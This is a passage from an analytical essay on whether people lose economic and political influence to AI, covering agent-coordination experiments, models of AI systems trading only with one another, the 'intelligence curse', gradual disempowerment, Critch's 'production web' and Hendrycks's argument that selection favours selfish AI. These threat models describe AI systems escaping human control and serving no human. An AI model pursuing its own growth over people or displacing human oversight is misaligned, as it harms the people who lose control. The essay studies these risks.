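Selfishness doesn't explain most of these failures. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, agents often offered an urgent patient a later appointment instead of moving a routine one. This behaviour is evidence against Krier's expectation that thousands of agents could form an effective coalition almost instantly.

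Fairly simple changes helped a lot. Clearer booking instructions raised the clinic teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, higher than the single agent's. Teams of four or eight also beat the single agent at sharing the computing budget when a lead agent ranked jobs by value, but teams of sixteen did not. None of the settings let agents bid against one another for the scarce resource, so they did not test the price system, which is Krier's main tool.

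The fixes also raise the political question of who should write the common rules or choose the lead agent. In these experiments, the researchers did. A single agent for everyone would avoid many coordination failures, but it would also be a single point of control, and anyone it treated badly would have no agent of their own to object.

### An economy in which AI systems buy only from one another

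Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, ask who would trade with whom in the long run. In their model, a fixed amount of money circulates, and each participant spends a constant fraction of what it has on each seller. Participant A gets satisfaction $a$ from each dollar it spends on its own products and $b$ from each dollar it spends on B's. If A spends a fraction $p$ of its money on B, and B spends a fraction $q$ of its money on A, then A's long-run satisfaction is

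$$V_A = \frac{q}{p+q}\,\big[\,pb + (1-p)a\,\big].$$

The first factor is the share of all money that A ends up holding. Suppose B spends everything on A, so $q = 1$. If A buys nothing from B, it ends up with all the money and gets $a$. If A spends everything on B, it holds half of the money and gets $b/2$. So buying from B is worthwhile only if B's products are at least twice as good per dollar as A's own.

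Cai and colleagues then consider two superintelligent AI systems and two people, and assume that every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI system than from either person. The AI systems never buy from people, so a dollar spent on AI products never comes back to people. A person who kept buying them would eventually run out of money. In equilibrium, people trade only with each other, and superintelligence is useless to them even though it makes better products. Even a person or a weaker AI system that offered 99% as much per dollar would get no business from the superintelligent systems.

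Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, give an example with a single unit of money, two people and one AI system. The first person gets 100 units of satisfaction by buying from the AI system but only 5 by buying from the second person. If she buys from the AI system, she never sees the money again. If she buys from the second person, he spends it on her, and she can spend it again two rounds later. If each round is worth $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, buying from him for ever is worth

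$$\frac{5}{1-\gamma^2},$$

which exceeds 100 only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.975. She must therefore be patient, and in each round she has to turn down something 20 times as good.

This boycott of AI works only if there are very few people. With only two, the money soon returns to whoever spent it. In a country of 100 million, someone who spent a dollar on a neighbour would get almost none of it back in her lifetime, so each person would do better by buying from the AI system. If everybody did that, AI systems would end up with all the money. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem because the participants in their model care only about the very long run. Personal agents could organise a binding agreement to buy from people, the kind of coalition Krier has in mind, but its members would have to accept much worse goods.

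The model also leaves out two ways money could return to people. A human seller could win customers by cutting her price, though perhaps to less than she could live on, but the model rules this out by fixing satisfaction per dollar. It also has the AI systems keep what they earn, whereas if people owned them, the money would come back as profits. The model therefore describes a world in which AI systems own wealth and spend it on one another, which Beren Millidge fears and current law does not allow.

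In such a world, a personal agent could get its user the best available price for her work, but even skilful bargaining wouldn't get her enough to live on if no AI system would pay that much.

### Relevant or merely represented?

Agents would be more useful to people who own something. Millidge thinks owners lose ground partly because AI systems know better than the owners do what their property can earn. A loyal agent as capable as those systems could work out the full price and charge it. If such agents cut the portion of their ownership share that people lost each time the economy doubled from 25% to 1%, people would be about 16 times as rich after ten doublings as they would be without the agents. Agents could also monitor AI managers on shareholders' behalf.

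These benefits would go mainly to people with property, and the gaps between them could widen if some had better agents than others. If one person's agent earned 12% a year and another's earned 10%, the first person would be about 1.7 times as rich after 30 years, assuming they started with equal savings and spent none of the returns. People who owned nothing would depend on their agents to claim public payments and defend their legal rights, which could still make a great difference to their lives.

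A person whose AI agents act for her would be like a child with a trust fund. The child's lawyers and investment managers may be excellent, and she may live very well, but nobody needs anything from her. She still matters only because the money is spent on what she wants. An adult would have more control than the child, since she could instruct her agent or replace it. But a child can eventually learn enough to judge her trustees' work, while people might understand less of their agents' work each year as the agents improved.

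## Would people lose influence even if no AI set out to take it?

Several writers expect governments and companies to serve people less and less once they no longer need people's work, even if every AI system obeys its owner and the law. A child with a trust fund is safe because courts make her trustees act for her. If everyone lived like that, they would all depend on courts and governments that no longer needed their work.

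The argument that people would lose influence starts with the reasons institutions now have to treat them well. A government that spends $120,000 on a girl's schooling might collect an extra $300,000 in tax over her working life. It may also need her as a soldier or a judge, and her employer has to treat her decently or lose her to a rival. If machines did all this work, her schooling would bring in no extra tax, and she could no longer put pressure on anyone by going on strike.

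### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that once powerful organizations get their income from AI, they will stop investing in people. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments and more poverty than countries that earn their income from many industries.

Rudolf Laine argues that talent is surprisingly hard to buy at present. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX became far more successful. Laine thinks AI would remove this limit, because anyone with enough chips could run another copy of the best AI engineer. Rich people and governments could then get results without persuading talented people to help them, and nobody could rise from poverty by being unusually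 good at something. He fears that whoever held wealth and power when AGI arrived would keep them permanently, even if everyone else lived in comfort.

He accepts that states also became kinder because liberal ideas spread and richer societies could afford it. But he thinks people underrate how much states gained from being kinder. Since the Industrial Revolution, states have needed educated workers, prosperous customers and scientists who are free to think in order to be strong.

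Technology can change what a strong state needs. Drago and Laine cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power then spread and inequality fell. Robot armies would be more like bronze than iron, because whoever owned them would need few other people.

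Drago and Laine answer the common objection that parents will always want human teachers by arguing that governments would have no reason to fund the schools. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies came to provide as large a share as oil does in those countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the "intelligence curse" had begun.

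### How strong is the evidence from oil states?

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare two countries that each earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money. Both countries had autocratic rulers who did not need their people's taxes.

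Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion and bought support with schools and hospitals. On this account, people would be worse off after AGI, because a government with AI surveillance and armed drones would have much less to fear from a rebellion and so less reason to provide for them.

Studies of many countries give weaker support to the resource curse than Drago and Laine suggest. In 2016, Havranek and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of economic growth. About 40% found that natural resources slowed growth, 40% found no effect and 20% found that resources helped.

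The intelligence curse depends more on how oil affects democracy, and that evidence is also mixed. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over long periods and concluded in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that it had done so since about 1980, after many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, the danger comes from rulers collecting the money directly. A government that owned its country's AI industry would be in that position, while one that taxed private AI companies would have to bargain with those companies, but still not with its citizens.

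Norway is the usual counterexample. Its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Drago and Laine point out that Norway had a stable democracy and honest officials long before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and still needs nurses, engineers and soldiers. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, but there has not yet been a real case to show whether they can survive when the state needs hardly anyone.

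Qatar is a better test of what happens to people whose work a state can do without. Foreigners make up about nine-tenths of its population and do nearly all the work in private companies. Citizens, whose work matters much less, get free health care and secure government jobs, while the foreign workers have far fewer rights. So how well a state treats people can depend more on whether they count as members than on how useful their work is. But Qatar has few citizens and its rulers need their loyalty, while an AI-run state might not need loyalty from anyone.

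### From the economy to culture and the state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument beyond governments. They think people keep institutions serving their interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly without intending to, because institutions can't run without them. They consider this dependence more important than the deliberate acts, and easier to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

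Competition pushes companies to let AI make decisions as well as do the work, because companies that wait for human approval fall behind. People also stop preparing for jobs they expect to disappear. If students avoid radiology because they think AI will take it over, hospitals run short of radiologists and have to automate sooner. As wages shrink, people account for less of total spending, and companies make fewer things for them. People might still be richer than today (which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment), or they might be unable to afford land and energy (absolute disempowerment).

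Culture has so far needed human minds to carry it, so a sect that tells its members to starve themselves can't last long. If AI systems could spread and improve ideas without people, an idea could do far more harm to people and still survive. An early and harmless example is Sydney, a moody personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Journalists and users wrote so much about Sydney that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now make even other companies' models imitate it.

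Human-made culture could flourish even as people lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways livelier than ever but have little influence over the countries around them. AI companions could also draw people away from one another by offering unlimited patience, which no human friend has.

States need people to pay taxes, enforce laws and fight, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A robot army might have obeyed the order to attack. Politicians might also ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, until they made few of the decisions themselves, even though elected people still held every office.

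People usually expect one institution to correct another, as when governments regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can spread the damage:

| Where people lose influence | How it weakens them elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Economy | Companies can outspend voters on lobbying, and can pay for advertising that makes automation popular |
| Culture | AI systems shape what people buy and how they vote |
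| State | People who live on government payments have more to lose by opposing the government |

Attempts to help can also move the problem from the economy to politics. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people are no longer poor, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

A simple model, which Kulveit and colleagues don't use, shows how much these connections matter. Let $L$ be the fraction of their influence that people have lost, and suppose that they lose it equally fast in the economy, culture and the state:

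$$\frac{dL}{dt} = (a + bL)(1-L).$$

Here $a$ is the rate at which automation alone reduces people's influence, and $b$ measures how much earlier losses speed up later ones. If $a$ is 1% a year and $b$ is zero, people lose half of their influence in 69 years and nine-tenths in 230. If $b$ is 0.1, they lose half in 23 years and nine-tenths in 42. The difference is hard to see at the start, because people lose the first tenth in about seven years instead of ten or eleven.

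But if losing influence makes people fight back, $b$ is negative. With $b = -0.1$, the loss stops at 10%. Something like this happened after the Industrial Revolution, when workers formed unions and won the vote and safer factories. However, those workers could stop production by striking, which people could not do after AGI. So whether resistance succeeds depends on whether people act while employers and governments still need them.

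*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by bringing down a government or frightening investors long before AI ran everything. That might give people time to respond, though a country in chaos might respond badly.

### Firms that no longer serve anyone

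The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how a group of companies could end up serving no human. Companies automate their work to save time, then prefer to trade with other automated companies for the same reason. Suppose an order passes through ten companies, each of which takes one minute if AI runs it and a day if a person has to approve the deal. If one company needs a person's approval, the order takes just over a day instead of ten minutes. The other nine companies would soon replace the slow one.

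Eventually these companies could supply everything they needed from one another, including their own energy and machines. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell call this a "production web". Its companies would not need human workers or customers, so they would have no commercial reason to avoid poisoning people's air or water. In 2024 Critch put the chance of human extinction through a gradual loss of control at 50%. He attributed most of that risk to handovers between 2030 and 2040.

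Critch's account explains why companies would replace people with AI better than it explains why nobody would stop those companies afterwards. Automated companies would still have owners, most of whom need breathable air. Governments could also fine polluters or shut them down, as Critch and Russell recommend. Extinction would require owners to lose control of their companies and governments to lose control of pollution, so putting its probability at 50% seems too confident.

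Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by applying natural selection to AI. Natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. AI systems vary, developers build new ones from the most successful old ones, and customers abandon those that do worse. Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, because a system that uses resources to help people has less left for its own growth.

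Suppose that two AI-run companies start out equal and their capital grows 20% a year. One gives people 2% of its capital each year, and the other gives nothing. After $t$ years, the generous company's fraction of their combined capital is

$$\frac{0.98^t}{1 + 0.98^t},$$

which is 27% after 50 years and 12% after 100. Selection does favour the selfish company. But by year 50 the generous one has grown more than 3,000-fold, and its payments to people have grown with it.

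Supporting people costs even less if the payment stays fixed. Suppose that the generous company starts with $100 million and gives people $2 million every year. Its capital after $t$ years, in millions of dollars, is

$$10 + 90 \times 1.2^t,$$

so it never falls more than 10% behind its selfish rival. At 5% growth, it would fall up to 40% behind. Selection therefore need not eliminate generosity in a fast-growing economy, provided that the companies compete only by growing. If they fought wars in which the stronger side took everything, even a 10% disadvantage could be fatal.

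Laws can also change what selection favours. If a company that neglected people were fined 3% of its capital each year, a company that gave people 2% of its capital each year would grow faster. This works only while companies can't use their wealth to control the government that sets the fines.

### Would good advice, votes or wealth protect people?

Aligned AI systems could warn people that automation would weaken their position, but competition could still push them to automate. People who asked what would happen if they automated the courts might get an honest answer and decide against it. A chief executive who knew the consequences of automation would still go ahead if her competitors were going to. People have sometimes acted together on such warnings, as when governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry could replace those chemicals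 fairly cheaply. Governments have done much less about carbon dioxide, despite decades of similar warnings, because giving up fossil fuels costs more.

AI could also make agreement easier, for example through the personal bargaining agents that Seb Krier proposes. Drago and Laine think this might work eventually, but they expect AI to replace workers before the necessary technology and institutions exist.

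Voters would also keep their formal power, and the vote can protect people who don't work. Rich democracies already spend heavily on pensioners. For the vote to protect everyone this way, elections would have to stay fair, the machines running the government would have to obey the winners, and voters would have to understand enough to ask for the right things. Most people don't have this protection now. Laine notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

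Another reply is that supporting people would cost a much richer economy almost nothing. The fixed-payment example supports this only if necessities stay affordable, and they might not if AI companies bid up the prices of land and energy.

A rich state or a few rich individuals could afford to be generous. Laine calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, their wealth would have to double only 16 times for that share to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. But someone would have to want to give the money away, and keep wanting to. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person and spent it very differently. Wealth doesn't end rivalry between states either. Drago and Laine observe that international tensions have risen recently although the world is richer than ever.

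A peaceful loss of influence to AI systems might leave people with none of the protections that European aristocrats had when they lost power over the past two centuries. Some people doubt that such a loss would be so bad, since hardly anyone regrets the aristocrats' decline and many of their descendants live better than their ancestors did. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, under laws that gave them the same vote as everyone else, and they could still earn a living.

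### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late 2026, the leaders of AI companies began to argue in public about whether people should deliberately hand over power. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society, and he urged the audience to reject it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry think this outcome is inevitable, but he did not say they all think it is good.

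*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a similar view held by an employee of a large AI laboratory. He did not want a benevolent AI to rule people permanently, but he saw no other option after superintelligence and thought it much better than everyone dying.

The argument became a public dispute on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei has also said that people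 will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

Rivals took the opposite position without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism.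 I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

These companies compete for customers and political favour, so their leaders' statements are weak evidence of what they would do. Amodei's distinction makes sense for a single task such as driving, because the passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go. It is less clear for many tasks together. Deciding one claim for disability benefit is a task, but an AI system that decided every claim would largely determine who counted as disabled. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September. Nobody at the company had to believe in a handover for this to happen, since programmers presumably just found Claude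 useful.

### Laws, limits and wider ownership

Governments could require people to make certain decisions, but requiring only a signature would achieve little. An official who had to approve 1,000 AI-drafted decisions in an eight-hour day would have 29 seconds for each. Spending ten minutes on each would take 21 officials. A useful law would therefore have to specify how much time people spend and what they must understand, and somebody would have to pay for that time.

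Kulveit and colleagues favour such laws, along with limits on what AI systems may own, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. Companies will try harder to evade a rule the more it costs them, and a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind countries that don't. They also want governments to measure the problem, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and what share of GDP goes to AI rather than to labour and ordinary capital.

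OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". It also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Both are possible for a while, but a company that meant to keep the limit would eventually have to stop building smarter AI. It would also need its rivals to stop, or customers could switch to one that didn't.

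In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes that a citizens' assembly, independent of AI laboratories and national governments, decide how fast AI should advance. Independence would protect the assembly from lobbying by governments, but it would still need them to enforce its decisions.

Drago and Laine would rather change the incentives. In the short term, they want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. In the long term, they want AI systems that answer to individual users, so that everyone controls part of the AI economy. They also want better defences against dangerous uses of AI, because fear of those dangers gives governments a reason to let only a few people control the technology.

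Wider ownership addresses one of Kulveit and colleagues' worries better than government payments do. A government can cut payments in its next budget, but it would find it harder to confiscate shares that citizens hold in their own names. Shares also come with votes on how companies behave. But citizens, like other owners, could end up owning a smaller part of the economy as it grew, and they would still need courts to enforce their claims.

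All these safeguards would be easier to introduce before AGI than after. Laine wants people to secure protections while states still depend on their work, much as Norway built its democracy before it found oil.
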